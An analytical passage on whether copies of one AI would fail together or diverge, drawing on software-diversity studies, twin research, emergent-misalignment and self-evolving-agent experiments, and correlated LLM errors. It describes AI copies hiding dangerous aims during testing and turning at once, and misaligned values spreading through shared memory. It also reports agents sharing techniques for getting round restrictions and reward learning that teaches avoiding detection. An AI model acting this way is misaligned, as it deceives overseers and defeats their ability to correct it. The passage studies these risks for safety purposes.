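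They defended the quality of the programs by noting that the average failure rate was 0.07%, far lower than in the UCLA experiments that had published a rate. They also found no evidence that UCLA's latest experiment, which had reached different results, had tested independence. Its report counted identical faults, but a voting system can fail whenever several versions fail on the same input, even if their faults are different. UCLA's 64-page specification, they argued, also told programmers which algorithms to use, and so left less room for diversity than their own specification did. Finally, a NASA group that included one of the critics, John Kelly, had repeated the analysis on 20 programs written with methods close to UCLA's and had also rejected independence.

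This reply seems persuasive on the narrow question of whether the programs failed independently, and later evidence supports it. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same task to AI coding agents and found 429 coincident failures among 48 programs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

Diversity still helped in Knight and Leveson's data. Letting three programs vote cut the average failure rate from 0.07% to 0.004%, although independence would have implied a rate of roughly 0.0001%. *Modeling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) sums up the later research as showing that diverse versions are more reliable than a single one, though researchers disagree about how much more, and that the assumption of independence does not hold.

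Adding more versions also helps less when they tend to fail together. In a hypothetical example from Eckhardt and Lee, each program fails on average twice in 10,000 runs. A voting system would need 17 of these programs to get its failure rate below one in a billion, compared with five if their failures were independent. If 60% of programmers would get some kind of input wrong, adding more programs makes a wrong majority more likely on that input.

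The tenfold excess shows that people working apart, with different training and no common starting point, can still fail on the same cases. We can't infer much from it about how often AI copies would fail together, because the students' programs did not learn or have values. But copies of one AI start out identical, so there is even less reason to assume they fail independently, at least until they have had time to diverge.

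### How every copy could turn at once

The simplest way for all the copies to fail together is through hidden plotting. The AI already has dangerous aims when its developer saves the snapshot, understands that revealing them would lead to correction, and behaves well while it waits for an opportunity. The developer may miss this by assuming the AI is not yet clever enough to deceive anyone. Every copy then starts work with the same aims and the same reason to hide them.

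The other routes do not require the AI to be plotting anything during testing, so a developer who could read all its thoughts then might find nothing wrong. One route is longer reflection. People busy with work and family sometimes get a few free weeks to think about their lives and decide they want something different. An AI at work may also have far more time to think than it had during testing, and may conclude that obeying people is not the best way to serve what it values. If that reasoning follows naturally from values in the snapshot, many copies could reach the same conclusion separately, and the first to reach it could explain it to the rest.

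New experiences can have a similar effect. A person who has never had the chance to steal a fortune may not know whether they would take it, and an AI may likewise not know what it would do in a situation it has never faced. If the situation arises at one firm, it may lead one copy to misbehave. But some events reach nearly every copy at once. Suppose news breaks that the company will erase all 1,000 copies and replace them with a new model. Each copy now has to evaluate plans it has never considered, on the same day as the others.

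Drift affects these routes differently. Copies that have spent years apart may no longer share the aims behind a plot, or may reach different answers when they reflect on the same question. A news story still reaches all of them, but they may react to it differently.

Copies can also pass a failure on. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* describes how values that arise in one running copy of an AI could reach later ones through a shared long-term memory. Values that favour gaining long-term influence might spread especially well, because they give a copy a reason to pass them on. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* adds other channels, such as code that many copies work on and, in future, perhaps shared updates to the weights. According to the second paper, such spread is quite unlikely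 to produce consistently hostile AIs at present, but it is still the most plausible way for current systems to become so. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's have already pooled answers and techniques for getting round their restrictions, in 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki.

The hidden-factor model does not cover cases where one dangerous copy can make others dangerous, because this spread changes the average number of dangerous copies as well as the dependence between them. The 1,000 independent copies have a 63% chance of producing at least one dangerous copy. If a single dangerous copy could convert all the others, there would be a 63% chance of having 1,000 dangerous copies, and the expected number would rise from one to about 632. The population would have the high chance of a first failure found among independent copies,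 along with the scale of failure found when all copies fail together.

A developer would have great difficulty ruling out a common cause of failure by testing. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when failures must be extremely rare, no experiment can justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently. A further problem with AI copies is that 1,000 of them from one snapshot provide only one observation of whatever they have in common. If all 1,000 work for years without trouble, the developer learns a good deal about individual failures but very little about a cause that would affect all of them or none. To be 95% confident that such a cause has less than a 0.05% chance of occurring, the developer would have to watch about 6,000 separately built populations, each with its own snapshot,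 and see none fail.

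## How far, and in which direction, copies would drift

Both arguments depend on how far apart the copies' values drift and whether they drift in the same direction. Nobody has measured this in brain-like AGI, because no such AI exists. For now, we have to estimate it from human twins and from language models that researchers have retrained or allowed to rewrite their own memories.

### What shared drives could do

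Every copy of a brain-like AGI runs the same reward function, even after ten years. Whether that is reassuring depends on what the function rewards.

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes expects a bad outcome. He gives the example of someone with no social instincts watching a man called Ahmed queue for ice cream. The onlooker learns what Ahmed wants and what queueing gets him, but this doesn't make the onlooker want to queue or care whether Ahmed gets his ice cream. Most people would also feel some sympathy or an urge to fit in, and Byrnes traces both to innate drives. An AI without those drives would study people as it studies any other complicated mechanism. He thinks nobody yet knows how to write drives that would change this.

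If Byrnes is right, different jobs would hardly affect the value that matters most, which is caring about others. A copy that cooperates at the freight broker because it benefits from cooperating would stop when it no longer benefited, and so would the copy at the hospital supplier. Byrnes mentions psychologists who tried to teach psychopaths to care about others and only taught them to fake it better. The copies might then develop very different habits but remain about equally callous.

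The drive in our earlier example gives reward when people approve. Byrnes argues that this kind of reward cannot distinguish "don't do bad things" from "don't get caught doing bad things", and that a strong learner will end up with the latter. One copy has learned to be candid and the other to write pleasant reports, but both may have learned to control what their managers see. If so, they would be drifting in the same bad direction despite the visible difference between them.

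Good drives would pull copies just as steadily the other way. Byrnes guesses that the human genome builds in compassion and respect for norms with the equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines of code, and he is trying to work out what those lines are. A developer who had them could give them to every copy, and a copy that picked up a cruel habit at work would keep finding it unrewarding. This is the pull back towards the start in the random-walk model. A copy that edited its own reward function would lose this pull, because it would no longer have the drives that might have corrected the mistake.

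All this is theory, and many language model researchers are less pessimistic. Byrnes himself thinks today's models are mostly nice because they got their habits by imitating human text. He expects brain-like AGI to lack this advantage.

### One set of genes, two lives

Identical twins are the closest natural equivalent to two copies of one design. Researchers give pairs of identical twins a questionnaire and calculate the correlation between the twins' scores, which is 1 if twins always match and 0 if they are no more alike than strangers.

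*Genes, Culture and Conservatism* cites correlations in conservatism of 0.60 for identical male twins and 0.64 for identical female twins, from a large Australian sample. At the midpoint, 0.62, differences within pairs account for 38% of the variation in scores. The square root of 0.38 is about 0.62, so a thousand people with the same genes and the same kind of home would have a spread about 62% as wide as the general population's. Separate homes seem to add little. In a Minnesota study of twins who grew up apart, genes accounted for 56% of the variation, which implies a spread of about 66%.

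These figures overstate the real differences. *Justice sensitivity is undergirded by separate heritable motivations* notes that the differences between identical twins' scores include measurement error, so a twin who misreads a question counts as having different values. If error made up 15% of the variation in the Australian scores, the true spread would be about 52% of the population's. Even so, people with the same innate drives seem to cover at least half the ordinary range of political outlook, so their shared design does not fix their values.

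The pattern is similar for personality, with correlations usually near 0.5 for identical twins and well below that for fraternal twins, who share about half the genes that vary between people. *Missing compared to what?*, a critical review of twin research, describes a well-known analysis of traits such as extraversion and neuroticism that found a clear genetic component and "no trace" of any effect from the environment that twins share. If so, identical twins differ because of chance, measurement error and events that happen to only one of them. Two AI copies in the same firm might then grow apart about as much as two copies in different firms, although a workplace may not affect copies the way a childhood home affects twins.

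Crime is closer to what would make a copy dangerous. The criminologist Karl Christiansen traced about 3,600 pairs of Danish twins born between 1881 and 1910. Among male pairs in which at least one twin had a criminal record, both had one in 35% of the identical pairs and 13% of the fraternal pairs. So when one identical twin had a record, the other did about 52% of the time, compared with about 23% for fraternal twins. Genes explain only part of this, since twins who grow up together sometimes offend together. Most of the crimes also fell far short of very great harm. Even so, criminal records were strongly correlated between people with the same genes, though in nearly half the cases the other twin had none.

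These figures measure how much people spread apart, not which way they drift on average. If every twin in Australia became more conservative by the same amount, the correlations would not change. We therefore can't use them to detect a change that affects everyone, such as the cultural drift that worries the economist Robin Hanson.

Twins also start to diverge before birth, whereas copies would start after training, when they are more like adults, so it matters how firmly adults hold their values. Psychologists usually test this by giving the same people the same questionnaire years apart. In 2000 Brent Roberts and Wendy DelVecchio pooled 152 such studies of personality. Over about seven years, the correlation between the two tests was 0.54 for people of college age, 0.64 at age 30 and 0.74 between 50 and 70. People's rankings on personality traits evidently become more stable with age, but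 they keep shifting well into middle age.

Some evidence suggests that political values settle too. *Genes, Culture and Conservatism* describes research on twins aged 9 to 75 in which conservatism varied with age only until about age 20. Identical twins became noticeably more alike than fraternal twins only after 20, around when most people leave home. A pull from shared drives would produce roughly this pattern, but people with the same genes may also choose similar friends and jobs, which would have the same effect.

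Copies that start with identical adult values should therefore diverge more slowly than twins at first. It is harder to say how long that would last. Twins live in the same society, have similar bodies and face similar laws, whereas a copy might conduct 10,000 negotiations in a week, spend months among people who are trying to corrupt it, or rewrite part of its own code. Its drives would also lack the long record that human drives have in human societies. The twin figures show that one design can produce a wide range of values, but we can't use them to estimate how wide the range would be for a design nobody has built.

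### The same lesson, five times over

Researchers can give language models identical experience and see how much the results still differ. The most useful case is emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They trained models to answer ordinary programming requests with code that had undisclosed security flaws. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming.

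Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained the open model Qwen2.5-32B on the same 6,000 examples with five random seeds. A seed fixes the chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples. They used both LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged, and full fine-tuning, which changes every weight. They then asked each model eight open questions 100 times each, and another AI judged which answers were misaligned.

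| Seed | Add-on, flawed code | Add-on, secure code | All weights, flawed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.75% | 0.25% | 0.12% |
| 1 | 5.12% | 0.12% | 0.62% |
| 2 | 5.50% | 0.00% | 0.75% |
| 3 | 2.88% | 0.12% | 0.00% |
| 4 | 0.12% | 0.12% | 0.00% |

With the add-on, four of the five models became clearly worse than the models trained on secure code. The average rate of bad answers was 3.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points. The gap between 44 bad answers in 800 and one in 800 is too large to come from luck in sampling the answers. So copies of the same model, trained on the same examples, can end up behaving noticeably differently just because they saw the examples in a different order.

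The fifth model may have been affected too, however. Drake and Eberstadt had found a direction in the models' internal activity that separates misaligned answers from aligned ones. The models trained on flawed code moved along it by 7.9 units on average, compared with 0.4 for those trained on secure code. The fifth model moved by 6.6 units, though its secure-code counterpart also moved, by 2.0. A developer who judged the copies only by their answers would have seen one safe model and four bad ones, even though all five had shifted internally in the same direction. This bears on the common causes discussed in the previous section, because copies can share an internal shift before they share the behaviour.

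The training method mattered even more than the seed. When Drake and Eberstadt trained models on flawed code by changing all the weights, no model gave misaligned answers more than 0.75% of the time. Training on bad medical advice still produced about 22% misaligned answers under full fine-tuning, compared with 25% to 28% with a small add-on. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that the add-on has too little capacity to learn flawed programming as a separate skill, so training takes the shortcut of making the model act like a bad character it could already imitate. Nobody knows whether a brain-like AGI would have such shortcuts.

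Copies at different firms would differ because of their training data as well as chance. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compares three versions of one model, each trained on harmful advice about a different subject: medicine, finance or sport. On test prompts outside the subject of their training, they gave misaligned answers at similar rates of 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% respectively.

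The different lessons may also have led to the same kind of change. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes earlier work in which models with different narrow training converged on nearly the same internal direction. Removing that direction from one model cut its misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%. Drake and Eberstadt found less overlap. On a stricter measure, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, flawed code and bad medical advice scored 0.27, and the other pairs of lessons scored between 0.03 and 0.12. The changes seem related, but not all identical.

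Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, trained a model on risky financial advice and varied how fast it learned at each stage, to see whether some schedule would teach the advice with less harm to its general behaviour. No schedule did so to any meaningful degree. They also found that the questions on which a retrained model went wrong depended partly on what the model was like before any safety training, with a typical correlation of about 0.3. That starting point can apparently still affect where copies drift, even when developers thought they had trained it away.

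*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment was highly sensitive to minor features of the training data, and that models could repeatedly become misaligned and recover. This gives reason to doubt that the bad region is very hard for models to leave. If values change that easily, these experiments may reflect how the models respond to a style of text more than they reflect lasting values.

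Training can spread good behaviour in the same way. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) started with one small model that would help with anything and wrote four constitutions for it. Three followed established schools of ethics, and the fourth told the AI to be subordinate to humans. They trained each version on 500 ordinary helpful answers and 500 safe answers revised to fit its constitution. Even when the safe answers covered only harassment, or only illegal acts, every version became safer on other subjects too. Each version also took on the outlook of its constitution. The consequentialist version, for example, agreed more with consequentialist statements than with appeals to fixed rules. A supporter of the diversity argument would want this combination of different values and greater safety.

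### Agents that learn from ordinary work

In all of those experiments, researchers chose lessons that they expected to do harm or good, but the copies at our 1,000 firms would learn from freight schedules and customer complaints. The closest evidence for that kind of learning comes from self-evolving agents, AI systems that improve themselves by rewriting their memory, tools or weights as they work.

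Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested several kinds of drift in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. Every model that had trained itself on problems it generated became less safe, even though the data contained nothing explicitly harmful. The team checked two of these models every ten training steps and found that safety fell gradually. In another test, a programming agent wrote strategy notes based on its past work. It refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before it had the notes and 54.4% with them.

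One of their agents, which handled simulated customer service for 100 rounds, changed abruptly at round 60. Its answers to ten test questions had stayed about as safe as at the start, but then became much less safe. The logs show that the agent had just granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and from then on it treated refunds as the way to earn good ratings. A copy of the same agent that never met that customer might have carried on as before. A single run cannot show how common such jumps are, but the model of many small steps leaves them out.

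The best evidence that copies would drift in a common direction comes from *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave seven language models, all from 2025 or earlier, memories of harmless web and household tasks, then tested them with harmful requests on three benchmarks. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose in all 21 combinations of model and benchmark, by about 2 to 14 percentage points. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it rose from 17% to 23% on one web benchmark.

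The content of the memories, rather than the longer prompts, seems to have caused the change. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length, the models did about as well as they had at the start. The memories record how to get a task done and contain almost nothing about when to refuse one, so an agent that consults them becomes more inclined to act. In another experiment, seven agents kept adding memories as they worked. Their safety fell early, and none returned to its original level.

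This could be a common cause that has nothing to do with the snapshot. Seven different models drifted in the same direction because their work had something in common, and nearly every employer wants tasks finished. Copies working for a freight broker and a games company might learn different trades but become similarly reluctant to say no. Memories of refusing harmful requests reduced the problem, but the agents then began to refuse harmless ones.

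Not every change is for the worse. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that had revised their own instructions, memory or tools with otherwise identical agents that had not. Across 3,435 attempts each, the revised agents failed a safety test 1,105 times and the unrevised agents 833 times. In 514 cases only the revised agent failed, and in 242 only the unrevised one did. Some of those 242 are probably luck, since an agent can fail once and succeed on the next try, but some may be real improvements. The failure rates don't show how often agents would fail in everyday work, because the team used software to search for tasks on which revised agents would fail.

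Das and colleagues needed that search partly because the agents' behavior varied so much between runs. On the same task, an agent could make a harmful revision in one run, a different revision in another and none in a third. Changes to the weights also vary between runs. *From Acting to Learning* (2026) describes four repeat training runs that used the same starting point, recipe and processors as the originals. All four ended with different weights, and their success rates on tasks ranged from 4.7 percentage points below the originals to 1.6 above. So copies would drift apart somewhat even if they all did identical work.

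*A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) concludes that safety eroded along every path of self-modification that researchers had examined, although nearly all the evidence concerned text and code. *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) calls decline inevitable in a closed society of agents, by analogy with the physical law that disorder increases. The analogy is weak, because the law gives no way to tell which values count as disorder. The paper also describes more interesting evidence from logs, in which agents that might at first have refused a dangerous plan came to accept one as "academic exploration", and some added details of their own.

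We should be careful in applying these results to brain-like AGI. Safety researchers tend to publish cases where safety fails, so the decline may look more universal than it is. The tests mostly count harmful requests that an agent failed to refuse, and an agent can become too obliging without wanting to harm anyone. Most of these agents also changed only their notes or tools, which a developer could delete. The results make it plausible that ordinary work pushes many agents the same way, but they don't show whether years of it would make even one copy dangerous.

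None of these experiments placed many copies of one learning agent in different jobs and compared their values afterwards. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) comes closest, with 50 agents in each of ten simulated worlds. The overall patterns of behaviour and friendship were much the same in all ten. In another world, the researchers added an agent with an authoritarian personality. When they gave its memories to an ordinary agent, or the reverse, the resulting agent's behaviour fell between the two, so both starting character and later experience mattered. If copies of a brain-like AGI drifted in the same way, a developer might be unable to predict what any one of them would become but still be able to make a fair guess about the average, provided that somebody had already run a similar population for as long.

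## The argument that differing values limit the damage

If nobody can predict what any one copy will come to value, that sounds like a reason for alarm, but supporters of the diversity argument see some protection in it. Their argument has four premises:

1. Nobody can be sure that the snapshot's values are good.
2. If the copies stay identical, any flaw in those values will be present in all of them.
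3. If the copies' values differ, fewer copies will share any given flaw.
4. The sound copies can then limit the harm that the flawed ones do.

The fourth premise depends on whether safe copies can stop a dangerous one in time, which the next section covers. The other three are about where flaws come from and how widely copies share them.

### Doubts about the snapshot

The first premise is easy to accept, because a developer can test a snapshot only in situations someone has thought of, and an AI that was hiding its aims would pass those tests anyway. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) goes further and offers a proof that no sufficiently general AI can be perfectly aligned, meaning guaranteed to always act in line with human values.

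The proof, in the paper's Supplementary Information, uses Alan Turing's result that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually finish or run forever. An AI agent could run another program in the background and keep changing its answers until that program finishes, so its behaviour would settle only if the program finished. A general method for determining whether an agent's behaviour will settle could therefore be used to determine whether any program will finish. Turing showed that this is impossible, so no such method exists.

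The proof is sound, but a developer doesn't need a method that works for every possible agent. Programmers often prove that a particular program will finish, and a developer could likewise choose to build a kind of AI that is easier to check. The proof is also about whether an agent's behaviour settles, not whether it is good. An agent might settle on something terrible, or vary forever among harmless answers.

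The proof gives even less support to diversity as the remedy. A group of AIs running on computers amounts to one large program, so if the proof ruled out guarantees for a single AI, it would also rule them out for the group. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues write that steering an AI is “equally impossible” for the same reason, yet they propose that AIs should steer one another. The first premise is stronger without the proof, because the premise requires only ordinary uncertainty about the snapshot.

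### One flaw in every copy

The usual comparison for the second premise is farming. If every field grows the same crop, one disease can destroy the whole harvest, whereas with several crops, some would probably survive. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, warn against trusting this comparison too quickly. They mainly study hiring, where critics fear that if all firms rank applicants with the same algorithm, anyone it underrates will never find work.

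If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will end up without a job whether the firms share one algorithm or use 90 different ones, though sharing an algorithm may change who those ten are.

Hedden and Raghavan also question whether a shared algorithm has to be less accurate. In their simulations, firms hired better people when each had its own independent estimate of every applicant than when they all shared one estimate of the same quality. But they did best when they pooled their separate estimates and all used the average. A single system can therefore have the benefits of variety if its designers build variety into it, though Hedden and Raghavan doubt this would always be practical.

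They seem right about hiring, but the first point depends on a fixed number of jobs, as they acknowledge. One actor can win every film prize, so in that case they accept that a shared ranking would probably leave more people out. Dangerous copies are more like film prizes than jobs. If the copy at the freight broker turns dangerous, that does not prevent another copy from doing so, and all 1,000 can be dangerous at once.

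One of their points in favour of sharing does apply to copies of an AI. They suggest that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when every decision comes from the same algorithm. Similarly, a developer with 1,000 identical copies can learn about all of them by studying one and repair them all with one update. After three years of drift, each copy would need its own inspection and perhaps its own repair. This advantage matters a lot if flaws appear early and in mild forms, but very little if the first sign of a flaw is a catastrophe.

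### Differences that somebody chooses

A company worried about shared flaws could build AIs that differ from the start. Each AI company now uses a single constitution or similar document in training. *A Thousand AI Constitutions* (2026), from the Institute for Law and AI, proposes that each leading company instead write many constitutions, reflecting many sets of values, and build many kinds of AI from them. Its abstract gives four reasons: diversification would reduce risk, make AI more politically legitimate, unlock "emergent value" and avoid locking in one set of values. The last three could be good reasons even if diversification did not reduce risk.

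Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues call their version agentic neurodivergence. They would give each AI agent a different principle to work by. One might aim for the best outcomes, another might follow rules, a third might seek truth and a fourth might look for novelty. King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026) compares the result to a natural ecosystem, in which other AI systems can counterbalance one that starts to behave harmfully.

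Both proposals are for designed diversity, meaning differences in values that developers choose. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues define neurodivergence as “deliberate design” and contrast it with “stochastic variation”, or random differences. Drift is much closer to stochastic variation. Nobody chooses a drifting copy's values or tests them before the copy acts on them. Drifting copies may also all be moving in the same bad direction. An argument for designed diversity therefore doesn't automatically support letting copies drift.

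Designed diversity could greatly reduce the chance that most copies are dangerous. Suppose any one design has a 5% chance of a flaw that makes all its copies dangerous. If a company runs 1,000 copies of a single design, there is a 5% chance that all of them are dangerous. If it instead runs 50 copies of each of 20 designs, and the designs' flaws are independent, the chance that more than half of the copies are dangerous is less than one in a billion. But the chance that at least one design is flawed, making at least 50 copies dangerous, is 64%.

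The example assumes that the 20 designs have nothing important in common. If half of each design's risk came from something they all shared, such as the training method, there would still be about a 2.5% chance that all 20 were flawed. Halving the risk of total failure would be useful to the company, but the risk would still be far higher than the one in a billion that independence would give.

With brain-like AGI, the developers would have to give each of the 20 designs different drives or a different upbringing, because writing 20 constitutions would not be enough to make their values differ. Each new upbringing could cost about as much as the first. The designs' values would also start to drift once they were at work, so the company would have to deal with drift as well as the differences it had designed.

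### A test with debating models

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues tested their proposal by having language models debate ten ethical topics, including euthanasia, free speech and the exploitation of natural resources. In one setting, commercial models debated each other, and a human expert joined in to provoke them. The other setting used open models, which anyone can download and modify, and two of them had instructions to be subversive. One of these argued aggressively against putting humans first, and the other proposed extreme measures such as government by AI.

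The models took turns, with provocations scheduled 30%, 50% and 70% of the way through each debate. The debates produced 1,029 comments. The researchers used software to group the comments by meaning and to detect when a model changed its opinion.

The commercial models rarely changed their opinions, and their comments fell into five groups at most. The open models changed their opinions often, and their comments fell into more than 12 groups. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues think this variety makes a population of models more resilient, because the models are less likely to converge on one harmful view. But they concede that the divergence “risks misalignment if it is not controlled”.

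It is hard to tell how much of the difference came from the models, because the open models faced two AI provocateurs while the commercial models faced one human. The same researchers' longer preprint, *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025), says the open models' more varied ethical and risk profiles were likely due to the second provocateur.

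The reported results also don't show that a wide range of opinions makes the models safer. They record only what the models said in debate, and don't show one agent preventing another from doing harm. Two of the open models, Qwen and Dolphin-Phi, frequently agreed with the subversive agents. King's College London presents the commercial models' resistance to persuasion as a drawback, because it would make them harder to correct if they were already on a bad course. That is plausible, but if sound copies are supposed to restrain dangerous ones, we would want the sound copies to be hard to persuade.

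The Supplementary Information also claims that if the agents have "orthogonal", or unrelated, objectives, the chance that all of them adopt harmful behaviour falls exponentially as their number grows. This would follow if their failures were independent, but unrelated objectives do not guarantee independent failures. For example, control of the electricity grid might be useful both to an AI whose objective is to protect forests and to one whose objective is to prove theorems.

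Even if the agents are fully independent, the exponential claim covers only the case in which all of them turn harmful. The chance that at least one does still rises with the number of agents, so someone who believes the weakest-link argument could accept the claim and be no less worried.

### Variety around a wrong average

Variety is most useful against errors that point in different directions, because they cancel out. Suppose the copies' scores on the 0-to-100 scale ought to average 80, but the average has fallen to 60, with a spread of 10 points. If the company lets one randomly chosen copy make a decision, the expected squared error of its score is

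20² + 10² = 500

where the 20 is the shift that all the copies share and the 10 is the spread. If the company uses the average of n copies with independent deviations, the expected squared error is

20² + 10²/n

With 1,000 copies this comes to 400.1. Averaging has removed nearly all of the error from the spread but none from the shared shift, so even a million copies would not bring the figure below 400.

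The diversity argument requires only that enough sound copies remain when something goes wrong, even if the copies never vote or pool their judgements. To see whether drift could leave enough sound copies, suppose there is a 95% chance that the copies' average stays at 80 and a 5% chance that a flaw lowers it to 45. As before, any copy scoring below 50 is dangerous.

| Spread | Dangerous copies in 1,000 if the average is 80 | If the average is 45 | Expected number overall |
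|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1,000 | 50 |
| 10 | about 1 | about 691 | about 36 |
| 20 | about 67 | about 599 | about 93 |

A spread of 10 lowers the expected number of dangerous copies from 50 to 36, because some copies stay safe in the bad case. But it also raises the chance of having at least one dangerous copy from 5% to about 75%. With a spread of 20, the company gains about 90 more safe copies in the bad case but has 67 dangerous ones even when nothing is wrong with the average.

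In the bad case, the average score is past the danger line. If the scores are symmetrical around that average, more than half of the copies are dangerous, however widely the scores are spread. Drift that only spreads the copies out can therefore reduce the dangerous share from all of the copies to most of them, but it cannot bring it below half. Designed diversity could bring it below half, because each design has its own average, and a flaw that pushes one design's average past the line may not move the others.

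Drift might also move the copies' average. In the experiments with self-evolving agents, seven models all became more likely to carry out harmful requests after learning from harmless work. If years of ordinary jobs had a similar effect on brain-like AGI, the average would be more likely to end up past the line for copies that learn than for copies that do not. The 5% in the example would then be too low in the second and third rows, and the modest benefit of a spread of 10 could disappear.

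### Rare good actors and rare bad ones

A population's average matters less if a few unusual members can decide the outcome. *The value of moral diversity*, an article from the research organisation Forethought, explores this with a toy model. The article is about how many people should hold power after an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI improves extremely fast, but the same reasoning can apply to copies of an AI.

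Most powerholders in the model are easygoing, meaning they want a pleasant future nearby and don't care much what happens in distant galaxies. A few, whom Forethought calls bodhisattvas, want to fill those galaxies with flourishing beings. About as many are rivals, who want the same galaxies for something incompatible. If there are B bodhisattvas and R rivals, the future has B/(B + R) of its possible value. A small group of powerholders will probably include no bodhisattvas, so each additional powerholder raises the chance of having one.

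The opposite case is a destroyer, a powerholder who would ruin everything if they could. A single destroyer reduces the value of the future to zero. To see how this changes the result, we can take Forethought's illustrative rates of one bodhisattva and one rival per 10,000 people and add one destroyer per 100,000, which is within the range Forethought considers.

| Number of powerholders | Expected value without destroyers | With destroyers |
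|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 39% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 18% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 0.002% |

Adding powerholders helps at first, because at least one of them has to care about the distant galaxies. Once such a person, a bodhisattva, is likely to be present, adding more people brings little benefit and more danger. Forethought averages over a wide range of possible rates of destroyers and finds that diversity stops helping at about 10,000 powerholders. It gives this part of the model less weight because it thinks one person is somewhat unlikely to be able to destroy so much. Together, its models give a best number between 10,000 and a million. Forethought suspects that the optimum is higher, partly because the models leave out other reasons to spread power widely, and it warns that the figures depend heavily on guesses.

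This model's account of how one bad actor could do great harm seems to fit AI copies better than its account of how one good actor could do great good. A lone bodhisattva succeeds because nearly everybody else is content to leave the galaxies to whoever wants them. One good copy among 999 dangerous ones could not count on the others to be so indifferent. A destroyer can act without anyone's cooperation if it has the means to do irreversible harm. Forethought also assumes that its powerholders differ as much as two people chosen at random, but copies of a snapshot start out identical and might take years to diverge that much.

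### How often different language models make the same mistake

Nobody can yet measure how many flaws copies of a brain-like AGI would share. But many companies have built language models separately, with different data and designs, and researchers have measured how often their errors coincide. If separate development were enough to make flaws independent, these measurements should show it.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 349 models on 12,032 questions, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 71 models on another set of 14,042 questions, they agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% at random.

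Models from the same company shared more mistakes, but accuracy had a larger effect. In the second set, having the same developer raised a pair's agreement by about 2 percentage points, while having both models one standard deviation more accurate than average raised it by about 13.5 points. The more accurate models agreed on their errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

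In a simulated job market, Kim and colleagues gave each of 20 firms a randomly chosen model to rank applicants, and each firm interviewed its top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if the rankings had been unrelated. Hedden and Raghavan's point about a fixed number of jobs does not apply here, because several firms can interview the same person.

Two other works also found that language models tend to make the same mistakes. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) describes a test of more than 12,000 questions in which all 37 models got the same 160 wrong. If the models had guessed among the nine wrong answers to each question, the most popular one would have drawn about 23% of them. The actual share ranged fairly evenly from there up to 100%. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025)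 used a measure that adjusts for each model's accuracy and includes the probability it gives to every option, not just the one it picks. They also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

Goel and colleagues studied how this affects oversight, since companies increasingly use one AI to check another. They had AI judges grade other models' answers. One judge, Google's Gemma 2 27B, graded 38 models on about 8,700 questions each. The judges favoured models that resembled themselves. This gives reason to doubt the fourth premise of the diversity argument as well as the third, because a sound copy can't object to a flaw it shares.

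Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, dispute how much these figures show about the models. The difficulty of a question acts like the hidden condition in Eckhardt and Lee's coin example. Even if two models err independently on each question, both will tend to fail on the hard ones, so they will share more errors than their overall accuracy would suggest.

When Jo and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, much of the excess agreement in both of Kim's data sets disappeared, and for some pairs of models it turned slightly negative. They also prove that a flexible enough account of hidden factors can make any pattern of shared errors look independent. Whether models agree "too much" therefore depends on which factors the analyst adjusts for.

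This is a good objection to the claim that the models think alike, but a weaker one to the worry about joint failure. Both models still fail on the same cases, whatever the reason. Difficulty is itself a common cause of failure, and if it explains most shared errors, that could even weaken the diversity argument, since building different models would not make the hard cases easier.

Jo and colleagues also found that shared errors seemed to vanish when they analysed only OpenAI's models, because any question that all of those models failed simply looked hard. When they added models from other companies, some of which could answer those questions, the similarity among OpenAI's models reappeared. A developer who compared 1,000 copies only with one another might likewise mistake a blind spot they all inherited from the snapshot for a problem that no AI could solve.

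For one of the two data sets, Jo and colleagues could not determine whether the models were independent or too similar for the test to detect their dependence. In the other, which has more open models, they found clusters that matched the models' origins and concluded that some monoculture remains.

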